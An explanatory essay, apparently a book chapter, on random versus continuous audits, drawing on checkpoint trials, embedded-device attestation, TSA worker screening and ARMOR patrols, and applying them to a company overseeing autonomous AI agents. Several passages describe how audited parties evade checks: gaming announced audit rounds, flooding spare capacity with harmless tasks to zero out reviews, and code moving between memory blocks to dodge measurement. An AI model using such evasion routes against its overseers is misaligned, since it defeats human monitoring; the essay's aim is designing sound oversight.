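Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%. These reductions cover the campaign and the six weeks after it, according to the trial's registry entry (Banerjee et al., 2017). Checkpoints in a fixed place had no significant effect on either, even though police had chosen the location they thought would be most effective. Banerjee and colleagues found that drivers learned where the checkpoints were and changed their behaviour, and a driver who knows about a permanent checkpoint can take another road.

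Researchers estimated from a model of how drivers learn that police should carry out half of their checks on roads with less drink-driving. Checks there may catch fewer drunk drivers, but they leave drunk drivers fewer routes on which to avoid the police. A company auditing an autonomous system gains in the same way from checking some tasks with low suspicion scores.

The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Neighborhood*, an independent summary of the trial, reports that rotating checkpoints worked better when run two or three times a week than once a week. It also mentions signs that daytime accidents increased in the same areas, so some drivers may have moved their drinking to a time without checkpoints. It puts the fall in night-time accidents and deaths at 29% to 30%, which doesn't match the paper's figures, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

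A fixed check may still be useful for a short time. Drivers in the trial needed time to learn about fixed checks, so a campaign lasting one weekend might do best to stay at the worst spot. An overseer of software agents may benefit less from this delay, because the agents might share what they learn at once.

### Keeping the draw secret

Choosing audit dates at random is of little use if the overseer then announces them. Burnat and Davidson (2026) show this in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, using a simulation of a firm that reports on its own behaviour. The setting resembles the European Union's rules requiring large online platforms to publish reports every six months, but the simulation uses only synthetic data, and Burnat and Davidson make no claim about how often real firms cheat.

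The simulated firm reports a figure between 0% and 100% in each of 12 rounds, and wants it to look 5 percentage points higher than it is. In one version, the auditor verifies the figure in four rounds drawn at random. If the auditor announces those rounds in advance, the firm reports honestly in them and inflates its figure in the other eight. The auditor did not notice this in any of 30 runs. It did no better with audits at regular intervals. A rule to audit more often after seeing something suspicious didn't help either, because the firm was always honest in audited rounds and so nothing looked suspicious.

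Burnat and Davidson then kept the same random draw private and gave the firm two simple ways to respond:

| What the firm knows and does | Runs in which the auditor caught it | Average round of first detection (counting from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the draw, is honest in audited rounds | 0% | Never |
| Doesn't know the draw, always inflates | 100% | 1.3 |
| Doesn't know the draw, is honest in four rounds it guesses | 100% | 2.1 |

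The advantage of knowing the schedule disappeared completely, which follows almost directly from the set-up. A firm that always inflates its figures by an amount the auditor can recognise is bound to fail its first audit. A firm that guesses which four of the 12 rounds will be audited, and reports honestly only in those, has a 1-in-495 chance of escaping, because it must guess all four correctly. A firm that inflated its figure only once would have a two-in-three chance of escaping, even with a private draw.

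Detection also has no consequences in the simulation. The firm that always inflates keeps doing so after the auditor catches it, and misreports just as much in the unaudited rounds as the firm that knew the schedule. Burnat and Davidson give neither side any gains or losses, so their results can't show whether a private draw would deter a firm that had something to lose. The two sides also don't learn during a run.

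A secret draw doesn't help when the firm can weaken the evidence in the rounds the auditor checks. In another version, the firm based its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. The auditor allowed for chance variation, and the smaller sample widened its margin of error from about 3 percentage points to almost 10, enough to hide a 5-point exaggeration. Neither regular nor random audits detected the exaggeration. When the auditor rejected reports based on fewer than 500 cases, it caught the firm at its first audit, but the same rule would also flag an honest firm that had only 100 cases to report.

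## Checks run in a machine's idle time

A drone's flight computer adjusts the motors many times a second, and a late adjustment can be as dangerous as a wrong one. Engineers call this a *real-time system* because its control tasks have deadlines. Security checks usually compete with those tasks for processor time, so a drone that checked itself constantly might fail to steer in time. Vehicles and industrial controllers have the same problem.

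Even a single check can take too long. *Reconciling Remote Attestation and Safety-Critical Operation on Simple IoT Devices* (Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a fire alarm that reads its temperature sensor every second. To look for malicious software, the alarm's processor computes a short digital fingerprint of its memory. Fingerprinting one gigabyte would take about 7 seconds on a small single-board computer. If nothing can interrupt the check, a fire that breaks out just after the check begins will burn for several seconds before the alarm sounds.

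### Fitting checks around control tasks

Hasan, Mohan and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Opportunistic Execution for Integrating Security into Legacy Hard Real-Time Systems*, leave the control tasks exactly as they are and run security checks only in the *slack*, the processor time that control tasks don't use. The method has four steps:

1. Engineers record how often each control task runs and the longest it can take.
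2. They give every security check a lower priority than any control task. A check runs only when no control task is waiting, and it pauses as soon as one needs the processor.
3. For each check, they choose a desired interval between runs and a longest acceptable one.
4. A program searches for the shortest intervals at which every check can still finish before its next run is due. If the checks don't fit even at the longest acceptable intervals, the engineers have to change the design.

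The fourth step depends on how long a check can take in the worst case, when every control task becomes due at the same moment as the check. Call this time R. If the check needs w milliseconds of processor time, and each control task i needs w_i milliseconds every T_i milliseconds, then

R = w + the sum over all control tasks of ⌈R / T_i⌉ × w_i

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. R appears on both sides, so the program starts with a low guess and recalculates until the answer stops changing.

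Hasan, Mohan and colleagues (2019), in *Period Adaptation for Continuous Security Monitoring in Multicore Real-Time Systems*, give timings for a small rover. Its navigation task needs up to 240 milliseconds in every 500, and its camera task up to 1,120 in every 5,000. A check for unauthorised additions to the operating system needs 223. The rover used two processor cores, but suppose it had only one. In the worst case, the schedule would be:

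| Time (milliseconds) | What the processor does |
|---|---|
| 0–2,000 | Navigation for 240 of every 500, camera for the other 260 |
| 2,000–2,240 | Navigation |
| 2,240–2,320 | Camera finishes |
| 2,320–2,500 | First 180 of the check |
| 2,500–2,740 | Navigation |
| 2,740–2,783 | Last 43 of the check |

The formula gives the same result, since six runs of navigation, one of the camera task and the check itself take 2,783 milliseconds in total. Although the control tasks leave the processor idle about 30% of the time, a quarter-second check is guaranteed to run only once every 2.8 seconds.

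A longer check may not fit in the idle time available. The rover also ran Tripwire, a program that looks for changes to files, which needed up to 5,342 milliseconds per scan. On one core, a scan could take 18.9 seconds even with no other check running, but the researchers had set the longest acceptable interval at 10 seconds.

### How much sooner the checks find an attack

In simulations, the 2016 method mostly found intervals within 20% of the desired ones, on a scale where 0% is the desired interval and 100% is the longest acceptable one. If engineers want a check every 0.4 seconds and would accept one every 5 seconds, 20% on that scale is a check every 1.3 seconds, more than three times the desired interval.

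Hasan and colleagues also attacked a computer ten times and measured how long Tripwire took to detect each attack. In seven runs, detection was faster with the interval their method chose than with the longest acceptable interval, and in three it was slower. Less frequent checks can still detect an attack sooner if one happens to run just after it.

Later versions used more of the idle time. *A Design-Space Exploration for Allocating Security Tasks in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2017) reports that spreading checks across processor cores, instead of keeping them all on one, made detection about 20% faster with two cores and 30% faster with eight. On the rover, Hasan and colleagues let checks move to whichever core was free, which made detection 19% faster than assigning each check to a fixed core.

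*Contego* (2017), from the same line of research, raises the priority of checks and adds new ones when something looks suspicious. In tests with drone control software, it detected attacks 27% faster on average than the 2016 method.

All these percentages compare one way of scheduling checks with another, so they don't show how much detection the machines lose by not checking constantly. The experiments from 2017 and 2019 also assumed that a check always recognises an attack, so real detection delays would probably be longer.

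### When the machine is busy

Checks that depend on slack become rarest when the machine is busiest. Suppose the rover enters a cluttered room and its navigation task needs more time. It can still meet every control deadline in the cases below, but the quarter-second check takes far longer to finish:

| Navigation time in every 500 milliseconds | Idle time left by control tasks | Longest time to finish the check |
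|---|---|---|
| 240 | 29.6% | 2.8 seconds |
| 340 | 9.6% | 4.4 seconds |
| 380 | 1.6% | 15.0 seconds |

Engineers could plan for the busiest case and run the check every 15 seconds, but the rover would then leave most of its idle time unused on quiet days. If it checks whenever it is idle, anyone who can add to its workload can delay the checks.

The company would face the same problem if it had a program review its agents' tasks using spare server capacity. Suppose the servers can handle 102,000 tasks and reviews a day in total. On a normal day, with 100,000 tasks, the program reviews 2,000 of them. A contractor whose agent creates 2,000 harmless extra tasks reduces the audit probability to zero. To prevent this, the company has to reserve capacity for a minimum number of reviews and let some tasks wait.

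Raising the priority of checks, as *Contego* does, can slow the machine down unnecessarily. False alarms can trigger the extra checks, and an attacker might trigger them by faking signs of an attack. *Contego* still keeps control tasks within their deadlines, but they may finish later than usual.

Some machines can miss an occasional deadline and still work acceptably. Engineers call such systems *weakly hard*, and *REPOSE* (2026) examines what must be given up to secure them. If the rover could skip one photograph, for example, it would free 1,120 milliseconds, enough for five of the quarter-second checks.

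### Devices that measure themselves

An overseer often can't rely on a device's own report that it is healthy, because malicious software could fake the report. In *remote attestation*, the overseer sends the device a fresh request, and protected code on the device computes a fingerprint of its memory and authenticates it with a secret key. The overseer compares the result with the fingerprint of the correct software. The comparison only shows the device's state at the time of the request, so it misses malicious code that arrives and leaves between requests.

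*ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) separates measuring from reporting. The device measures its own memory at set times and stores each result with the time it was taken. The overseer collects the results later. Malicious code can delete or alter stored results, but it can't forge new ones without the key, so the overseer can detect the tampering. The device also needs a clock that software can't change, or malicious code could turn the clock back and replace a measurement that reveals it with a clean one.

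Suppose a device measures itself every hour and the overseer collects the results once a day. A 20-minute infection that starts at a random time has a one-in-three chance of showing up in the results. If the device measured itself only once a day, the chance would be 1 in 72. But measuring more often doesn't help the overseer learn of a lasting infection any sooner. If the last measurement comes just before the daily collection, the average detection delay is 12 hours either way.

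Collecting the results hardly disturbs the device. On a test board, measuring 10 megabytes took 286 milliseconds, while reading and sending a stored result took 0.015 milliseconds. The overseer can therefore collect results often, but the measurements themselves still take processor time. On a very slow processor, measuring just 10 kilobytes took 7 seconds.

If measurements follow a known schedule, malicious code could leave the device just before each one, so *ERASMUS* also describes a version with unpredictable intervals. The device calculates each interval from its secret key and hides the timer from other software.

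If an urgent task interrupts a measurement, the device can try again within an agreed window. But malicious code could also cause interruptions, so the overseer needs another way to judge whether each one was justified. Alternatively, a group of devices can take turns measuring themselves so that most of them remain available.

### Measuring memory in random order

Another approach lets control tasks interrupt a measurement. The processor measures memory one block at a time and can do other work between blocks. But if the order of the blocks is known, malicious code can avoid detection by moving from a block that hasn't been measured yet into one that has. *Remote attestation of IoT devices via SMARM* (2018) introduced the defence of measuring the blocks in a random order that other software can't read.

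Suppose the memory has n blocks, the malicious code fits into one of them, and it jumps to a randomly chosen block after each measurement. The code can't tell which block comes next, so each measurement has a 1/n chance of hitting it. The chance that it escapes all n measurements is

(1 − 1/n)^n

The chance that every measurement misses the code is 34.9% for 10 blocks and 36.6% for 100, and it approaches e^(−1), or about 37%, as the number of blocks grows. Dividing the memory into more blocks doesn't reduce this chance, because each measurement is less likely to hit the code but there are more measurements, so the average number of hits is always one.

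Code that stays still is certain to be measured eventually. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon (2026) explain in *SMARM+* that the code's best strategy is to move after every measurement, which gives it about a 37% chance of escaping when there are many blocks. If the code occupied two blocks, its chance would fall to about 14%, because both would have to escape.

If the measurement is repeated in a new random order each time, the code has a 37% chance of escaping each pass, so its chance of escaping all k passes is about e^(−k). That is 14% for two passes, 5% for three and less than 0.1% for seven. Seven passes take seven times as long as one, but control tasks can still run between blocks.

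Smaller blocks shorten the waits for control tasks but take more protected storage, because the device must store the order of all the blocks. At the fire alarm's speed, measuring a one-megabyte block would take about 7 milliseconds. A 256-megabyte memory has 256 blocks of that size, and storing their order takes only 256 bytes. With four-kilobyte blocks, each wait would be about 0.03 milliseconds, but storing the order would take 128 kilobytes, which many small devices can't spare.

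Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon tested the method on commercial chips running FreeRTOS and Zephyr, two operating systems for real-time devices. Control tasks ran almost normally with small blocks but performed badly with large ones. Their two improved versions calculate some or all of the order as they run instead of storing it, which changes running time and energy use.

Measuring memory in random order doesn't help against malicious code that erases itself when a measurement begins. Another defence locks the whole memory against changes at the start and releases each block once the processor has measured it. The table summarises how Carpent and colleagues compare these methods in *Reconciling Remote Attestation and Safety-Critical Operation on Simple IoT Devices*.

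| Method | Code that moves during a check | Code that erases itself as a check begins | Code that comes and goes between the overseer's requests | Can control tasks interrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted check on request | Caught | Caught | Missed | No |
| Random order | Probably caught | Missed | Missed | Yes, between blocks |
| Locked memory, released block by block | Caught | Caught | Missed | Yes, to some degree |
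| Scheduled self-measurement | Caught | Caught | Caught if present during a measurement | Not normally |

### Spot checks of stored data

Random checks also work for data that a machine stores for someone else. A customer who keeps a large archive with a storage company may want to know that it is intact without downloading all of it. In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007), the customer asks the server about a random set of blocks. The server reads those blocks and returns a short proof that it still has them. The customer can check the proof using a small amount of information that doesn't grow with the archive.

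If the server has lost or damaged 1% of the blocks, then by the earlier sampling formula a challenge covering about 300 blocks has a 95% chance of including a bad one. About 460 blocks raise the chance to 99%. With four-kilobyte blocks, the server reads less than two megabytes for either challenge, whether the archive holds one gigabyte or a thousand.

The company could use these checks if an outside firm stored its agents' logs. Spot checks would soon expose a firm that had discarded 1% of the logs to save space, but they would almost certainly miss the deletion of a single record, such as the record of a large theft.

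*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a later version of the work by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, adds protection against smaller amounts of damage. One way is to store extra data from which the customer can rebuild missing blocks. If the archive can recover from the loss of any 1% of its blocks, the spot checks only have to detect larger losses.

### Snapshots and constant watching

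Scheduled measurements and spot checks examine memory only when they run, so they can miss a brief change. Special hardware can detect such a change because it monitors memory continuously, for instance by observing every attempt to modify a protected region. Since this hardware works alongside the main processor, a heavy workload need not delay it.

Manufacturers usually have to build such hardware in from the start, and it adds to a device's cost and power use. In *ERASMUS*, even the self-measuring version of one small processor needed 13% to 14% more basic circuit components. A snapshot check that runs as ordinary software is easier to add to an old machine and to update when engineers learn what else to look for.

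Both approaches work best on memory that should never change, such as program code. Working data is harder to check because it changes constantly for legitimate reasons. For snapshots, Carpent and colleagues suggest that the device send the overseer a copy of this data if there is little of it, or erase it before the measurement if nobody needs it. Hardware that watches continuously would need rules to separate legitimate changes from malicious ones, and could miss any attack that the rules didn't cover.

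A correct fingerprint also doesn't mean that the software behaves well. If one of the company's agents sends refunds to the wrong accounts because of a flaw in its approved program, its memory will pass every check. The company can find the problem only by examining what the agent does.

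## Random screening at airports

American airports use both continuous monitoring and random audits. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) must screen every passenger and everything they carry aboard. A baggage handler with a security badge, however, faces largely random searches and can usually reach the aircraft without one.

Passengers may also face a random extra check, for instance at the boarding gate. Suppose ordinary screening catches 80% of weapons, and officers give 5% of passengers a second, independent search that also catches 80%. The chance of detecting a weapon rises only from 80% to 80.8%. The extra search is more useful against someone who has studied the checkpoint, because it can happen somewhere the attacker didn't prepare for.

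Aircrew fall between the two groups. A scheme that started at seven airports in 2011 gives pilots and other crew a faster way through security. TSA warned when it announced the scheme that participants would still face random screening, as the D.C. Circuit (2018), a federal appeals court, noted in a ruling on the scheme. Airlines now pay $19 a year for each employee who takes part, according to Crowell & Moring's *A Busy Week for Aviation Regulatory Developments* (2026).

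### Why workers face fewer checks

One reason airports screen workers at random is the number of times they enter restricted areas. TSA screened over 906 million passengers in 2025, according to A4A's *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026), a statement to Congress by the airlines' trade association. About 1.8 million workers can enter restricted areas unescorted, and many go in and out several times a shift. If each worked 220 days a year and entered three times a day, they would make almost 1.2 billion entries, more than the number of passengers screened. Screening workers at every entry would cost billions of dollars a year.

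TSA also knows more about workers than about most passengers. Before workers receive a badge, TSA is supposed to check their names against terrorist watch lists, and their fingerprints go through a criminal records check. This supports a lower audit probability only if the vetting works. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) describes an audit that found TSA had failed to enforce its own rules at about 20 airports. Some workers there kept active badges for months despite security notices that should have disqualified them. The same audit found that some workers were missing from the FBI's continuous monitoring of criminal records, according to Biometric Update's *TSA moves toward FBI national security checks as audit exposes identity failures*.

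TSA already knew of similar problems. *Security Policy Alert* (2026), a bulletin from the association of airport executives (AAAE), reports that TSA told airports in July 2026 that more of them were activating badges before vetting was complete. TSA had also found that some badge holders dropped out of an airport's records when the airport changed its software, which left gaps in their vetting. Even perfect vetting would miss a worker who has no past offences but later commits one.

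Workers also have more to lose than a passenger who may never use the airport again. Suppose an airport checks 20% of entries and each check has a sensitivity of 0.8, so q is 0.16. A $250 fine would then cost a smuggler $40 on average, but losing a job worth $20,000 in future earnings would add $3,200.

*Considerations for Full Employee Screening at Airports* (Houston, Kair and colleagues, 2026) describes an airport that fines workers $250 for a first prohibited item and $500 for a second. Others suspend workers' badges for a week to a month, or revoke them for the most serious offences. Some airports also penalise the employer, for example by making all its staff renew their badges more often.

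### The 2008 pilot

TSA began random checks of workers at one airport in 2005. On 5 March 2007, two airline employees smuggled 14 firearms and eight pounds of marijuana onto a flight from Orlando. Officers in Puerto Rico seized the guns and drugs only because of an anonymous tip. That month, TSA ordered random checks of workers at every commercial airport.

The checks were often easy to avoid. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general visited seven airports and found that most put the screening station in front of the workers' entrance, where a worker with something to hide could see it and use another door. One airport put the station behind the entrance, where workers couldn't avoid it. TSA also didn't track what share of workers it checked, so it didn't know the audit probability.

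Congress set aside $15 million for a trial to compare random checks with screening every worker. The trial ran at seven airports from May to July 2008. Three airports tested 100% screening, and the other four tested random and other enhanced checks, aiming to screen 20% of the workers who entered secured areas each day. The Homeland Security Institute, a research centre that helped TSA run the trial, concluded that random screening was "roughly" as effective at finding prohibited items and cost less.

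GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, rejected that conclusion. The GAO did not say that random screening was worse. It judged that the trial couldn't show which method was more cost-effective, for several reasons:

- Most airports found very few prohibited items, and some found none. TSA had warned workers in advance and put up signs at the entrances, so there may have been little to find.
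- Only two airports screened every worker. The third, which was the only very large airport of the three, did so at certain entrances for limited periods.
- Airports used different equipment and search methods, and chose the number of daily inspections in different ways.
- TSA had no comparable figures from before the trial, and no written plan for analysing the results or for dealing with workers who used other entrances.

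The small number of finds would be a serious problem on its own. Suppose full screening would find three items on average during the trial, and random screening a fifth as many. Random screening would still find at least as many items as full screening about one time in seven by chance alone. Finds are also hard to interpret, because a check will find nothing if it deters every smuggler or if the airport has no smugglers.

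### What full screening would cost

The Homeland Security Institute made rough national cost estimates from the trial. TSA made another estimate in 2020 at Congress's request, and GAO's *Airport Worker Screening* (2021) reviewed it.

| Estimate | Random screening | Full screening |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security Institute, 2008 | $1.8–6.6 billion in the first year | $5.7–14.9 billion in the first year |
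| TSA, 2020 | Not estimated | $2.9–3.6 billion to set up, then $2.5–3.1 billion a year |

In the 2008 estimates, random screening costs about 32% to 44% as much as full screening. If those estimates were based on the trial's target of screening 20% of workers, each random check would cost 1.6 to 2.2 times as much as a check under full screening. This is presumably because a checkpoint needs staff and equipment whether it stops one worker in five or all of them. An airport that screens a fifth of its workers should therefore expect to save much less than four-fifths of the cost. The company's audits don't have this problem, because each review costs $4 however many the company carries out.

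TSA's estimate of the annual cost comes to roughly $1,400 to $1,700 per worker. It covers staff, metal detectors, X-ray machines, explosives detectors, dogs, floor space and the time workers would spend queuing. The GAO found that TSA had followed most good practices in estimating the cost, but couldn't tell whether the figures included some common items, such as programme management.

The GAO was more critical of TSA's claim that full screening was feasible. TSA had considered only whether it would be "possible in an unconstrained environment". Some airports have no spare room for checkpoints, and others have floors that can't bear the equipment. TSA had also relied mainly on the experience of the largest airports. At small ones, the same employee may check in passengers, load bags and return to the desk. Searching that person every time they cross into the secure area could delay flights.

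TSA has long argued that random checks combined with vetting reduce the risk about as much as full screening would, for less money. Several official studies reached similar conclusions, although one of them was the 2008 trial. Since 2020, however, the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, have required countries to screen all workers before they enter restricted areas. Countries may use explosive-detection methods only part of the time, but must then use them unpredictably. In June 2020 the United States formally notified the agency that it would rely on its own combination of measures instead.

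### The 2023 requirement and the lawsuit

In October 2020, TSA proposed that airports carry out their own random checks of workers, in addition to those by TSA officers. Nearly all of the 170 airport operators that commented raised concerns. Airports objected to the cost and argued that screening workers was TSA's job. TSA adopted the rule with few changes in April 2023. It took effect that September at the largest airports, which had to search workers and their belongings at random and buy explosives-detection equipment.

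TSA gave airports a tool that calculated how many hours of screening they had to do and drew up a random schedule. TSA's own officers already used similar software, which chose the time and place of their checks. For the first year, TSA promised not to penalise airports that were trying in good faith to comply.

Several cities and an airport trade group sued TSA over its rule requiring airports to screen workers. The judges declined to suspend the rule while they considered the case (Chiem, 2024, *DC Circ. Won't Pause New TSA Airport Screening Mandate*). On 22 August 2025, they ruled against TSA because it had consulted airport operators but not the public, as Chief Judge Srinivasan explained in *City of Billings, et al. v. Transportation Security Administration* (2025). He explained that the law entitled the workers facing the searches to comment, and that their comments might have been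 useful. The court didn't decide whether TSA could make airports do the screening.

The judges struck down the rule but delayed the effect of their decision because ending the checks at once might endanger passengers. Airports still have to do random checks until TSA adopts a replacement or decides it doesn't need one. In October 2025, TSA let airports pause measures that had not yet come into force, such as the explosives-detection equipment, according to AAAE's *Security Policy Alert* (2025).

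As of July 2026, TSA was still drafting the new rule, which it called one of its highest regulatory priorities for the year. AAAE's *The Latest Airport Legislation from Washington*, a list of the association's bulletins up to 5 November 2026, includes no announcement of a proposed rule.

### Airports that screen nearly everyone

Some airports have gone beyond the requirement and chosen to search nearly all their workers, usually exempting police and emergency crews. Houston and colleagues interviewed staff at 26 American airports for their July 2026 study:

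| Size of airport | Screens nearly all workers | Random checks only | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hubs | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Regional airports | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Smaller airports | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Six of the 13 airports with only random checks were planning or considering full screening. Many intended to build the checkpoints during a terminal renovation, because adding them to an old building costs more. Set-up costs ranged from a few million dollars to more than $25 million at one major hub, and staff were typically the largest running cost. The 26 airports were not a random sample, so the table can't show how common full screening is nationally.

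Most airports with full screening introduced it after a scandal, and only a few formally assessed the risks first. In 2014, an airline employee in Atlanta used his badge to get more than 150 firearms past security and onto commercial flights. Between 2016 and 2018, undercover agents in Dallas recruited several airline employees to smuggle what the employees believed was methamphetamine. One supervisor agreed to carry what he thought were plastic explosives.

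These cases show that airports had a problem, but not that they needed to search everyone. If a smuggler makes 20 trips and the chance of catching him on each trip, q, is 0.16, the chance of catching him at least once is 97%. Random checks at that rate would have been a serious threat to anyone who smuggled regularly, provided they couldn't predict the checks. But a single bag of explosives would still have had an 84% chance of getting through.

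Airports that fully screen workers at the main entrances must continue random checks at the other doors, since a smuggler who knows about the checkpoint will look for another way in. Some airports also penalise workers who turn back when they see a check, which makes it harder to avoid a search by leaving.

### Randomised patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport had too few officers to cover every road into the airport, and too few dog teams to cover every terminal. In August 2007 they began using ARMOR, a program from the University of Southern California that chooses where to put checkpoints and dogs. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2008) describe it in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*. Police estimate how much an attack at each place would harm the public and benefit an attacker. The program then calculates how often to cover each place and draws a random schedule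 with those frequencies.

Suppose there is one patrol and two terminals, A and B. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at A and 1 at B, and fails if the patrol is there. The attacker has learned how often the patrol visits each terminal, but doesn't know where it is today. If the patrol spends a share x of its time at A, an attack there is worth 3 × (1 − x) on average, and an attack at B is worth x. The attacker picks the better of the two:

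| Share of time at A | Share of time at B | Average gain at A | Average gain at B | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best schedule makes both terminals equally attractive to the attacker. Setting 3 × (1 − x) equal to x gives x = 0.75, which limits the attacker's expected gain to 0.75. Any other split would let the attacker expect more from one of the terminals. The patrol has to choose at random each day, because an attacker who noticed a repeating cycle of three days at A and one at B would strike A on the fourth day and gain 3.

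Patrolling in proportion to value works only for two terminals. If a third terminal is worth 0.5, the patrol should ignore it, because the attacker can already get 0.75 elsewhere. If the third terminal is worth 1, the best schedule spends about 71% of the time at A and 14% at each of the others. This limits the attacker's expected gain to about 0.86, compared with 1.2 under a proportional schedule of 60%, 20% and 20%.

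The patrol's sensitivity also matters. If the patrol stops only 80% of attacks where it is present, it should spend 87.5% of its time at A, and the attacker's best result rises to 0.9.

ARMOR solves a larger version of this problem, with more places to protect and several possible types of attacker. It assumes that the police can commit to the frequencies and that attackers will observe them. Police can override the schedule when needed, though frequent overrides could bring back the habits the program was meant to remove.

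Evaluations of ARMOR have produced encouraging but weak evidence. In computer comparisons, its schedules did better than schedules that treated every place alike. But the comparisons used the same kind of estimates that ARMOR relies on, so they mainly show that the program solves the problem it was given. Officers at ARMOR's checkpoints found firearms on several occasions in January 2009, but nobody ran matching checkpoints on a different schedule, so there is no way to tell how many they would have found without the program.

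Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) discuss these difficulties in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* and recommend combining several imperfect kinds of evidence, including simulations, experiments with volunteers and the opinions of security staff. The absence of attacks is weak evidence that patrols work, because an airport that would suffer an attack every 20 years on average without patrols would still have a 61% chance of going ten years without one. The Indian trial of moving police checkpoints is stronger evidence that unpredictable checks work, although it involved drunk drivers, who don't plan as terrorists do.

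### Screening in proportion to suspicion

Officers choosing passengers for extra checks may have some idea of who is more likely to be dangerous. In *Strong Profiling Is Not Mathematically Optimal for Discovering Rare Malfeasors* (2009), William Press showed that checking people in proportion to suspicion can be no better than choosing them completely at random. Under that rule, someone who is 100 times as likely to be an attacker is 100 times as likely to be checked.

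Press considers a single attacker who keeps passing through checkpoints where officers don't know whom their colleagues have already checked. If person i is the attacker with probability a_i, and each check selects that person with probability r_i, the average number of checks needed to find the attacker is

the sum over all people of a_i / r_i

If r_i equals a_i, every term is 1, so the average is the number of people. Choosing everyone with equal probability gives the same average. The average is lowest when r_i is proportional to the square root of a_i, so a person who is 100 times as suspicious should be checked ten times as often.

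Suppose there is a 50% chance that the attacker is one of 100 travellers on a list, and that otherwise the attacker is one of 10,000 others. Each person on the list is then 100 times as likely to be the attacker as each person off it.

| Rule | Share of checks on listed people | Average checks if the attacker is listed | Average checks if not | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 1% | 10,100 | 10,100 | 10,100 |
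| In proportion to suspicion | 50% | 200 | 20,000 | 10,100 |
| Square root of suspicion | 9% | 1,100 | 11,000 | 6,050 |

Checking people in proportion to suspicion finds an attacker quickly if they are on the list, but if they aren't, it wastes half the checks on the same 100 innocent people. The square-root rule still checks those 100 more often than other people, but rechecks them much less.

Officers who kept a shared record could do better still by checking all 100 people on the list once and then working through everyone else, which would take about 2,600 checks on average. The company can use its logs to do the same with tasks, because it never needs to review the same task twice. The square-root rule is more relevant when the company repeatedly samples work from the same agents, most of which have done nothing wrong.

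The result depends heavily on the attacker passing through many times. If an attacker will pass only once, the aim is to maximise the chance of a check on that trip. If officers can check 100 of the 10,100 people, checking everyone on the list gives a 50% chance of selecting the attacker. Checking in proportion to suspicion gives about 25%, the square-root rule about 5%, and an equal chance for everyone about 1%. The square-root rule does worse here than the first two, the opposite of what Press's argument might suggest, so airports shouldn't use it as a general recipe.

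All these figures are also based on the assumptions that the suspicion scores are right and that attackers can't influence them. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) had already challenged the second assumption in *Carnival Booth*, a paper on computerised passenger profiling. A terrorist group can send its members on harmless flights, see which of them get extra checks, and choose an attacker from the rest. Random selection defeats this tactic because the group can't use the checks on one flight to predict who will be checked on the next. Under the square-root rule, the group could still learn which members were less likely to be checked, though the differences between members would be smaller than under strict proportionality.

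A group that knows the profile can also recruit people who don't fit it. Cotton and Li (2015) model a criminal organisation that does this in *Profiling, Screening, and Criminal Recruitment*. They find that the best policy moderately limits officers' freedom to profile, but that requiring them to treat every group equally never makes screening more effective. Models where attackers adapt therefore give some support to Press's conclusion that strong profiling is wasteful, but for different reasons.

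### Attackers who do not fear punishment

Airport screening is an imperfect example of replacing constant checks with random ones, because the threat of punishment deters only some of the people it is meant to stop. It can deter a worker who smuggles drugs for money, since that worker wants to keep the job and stay out of prison. An attacker who is ready to die loses nothing further if caught, so F is close to zero and no fine or prison sentence can make up for a low q.

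Such an attacker may still fear failure. If success is worth V, and the attacker gives up something worth C by trying, the attack is worthwhile only when

(1 − q) × V > C

C includes the effort of preparing the attack and the lost chance to use the same people and weapons elsewhere. In the two-terminal example, suppose the attacker could instead hit a target outside the airport for an average gain of 1. Under an even split of patrols, attacking terminal A is worth 1.5, so the attacker chooses the airport. Under the 75% and 25% schedule, the best attack at the airport is worth 0.75, so the attacker chooses the outside target, and the public may be no safer even though the airport is.

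Deterring someone this way requires a high probability of detection. If C is a third of V, q has to reach two-thirds. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the airport would have to check 83% of people, so it might as well check everyone. This is a much better reason for screening every passenger than the number of weapons that passengers carry. By the same reasoning, random checks of 20% of workers look inadequate against a worker who intends to die in an attack.

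Random checks work better against a plot that needs several steps. If workers have to carry parts of a bomb through security five times, and the chance q of catching each delivery is 0.16, the chance of catching at least one is 58%. Planners may also value certainty more than the formula reflects, since one failure can expose the whole group. And the people who send an attacker usually hope to survive, so punishment can still deter them.

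Random screening can also deter accomplices. The Dallas supervisor who agreed to carry explosives apparently wanted money and had a job to lose. If random checks make such people refuse, an attacker who needs their help may have to give up or pay more. This deterrence doesn't help when the attacker already has a badge.

Some attacks would get past even a search of every worker. In August 2018, a ground services agent took a small aircraft, which then crashed. A search at the entrance would probably have found nothing, because he needed only his access to the aircraft and some idea of how to fly it. The search's sensitivity to an attack like that is close to zero, so raising the audit probability from 20% to 100% makes almost no difference.

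The company faces a similar threat from a contractor that plans to steal a large sum and disappear. The contractor won't be around to pay a fine or lose the next contract, so the 1% audit would hardly deter it. The company should therefore review every transfer large enough to make disappearing worthwhile, and hold the money until the review is finished. It can keep random audits for contractors that plan to stay in business.

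## Sampling in financial and tax audits

Financial auditors check a sample of a company's transactions and then give an opinion on the accounts as a whole. They look for *material* errors, which are large enough to affect the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts, and don't promise that every figure is right.

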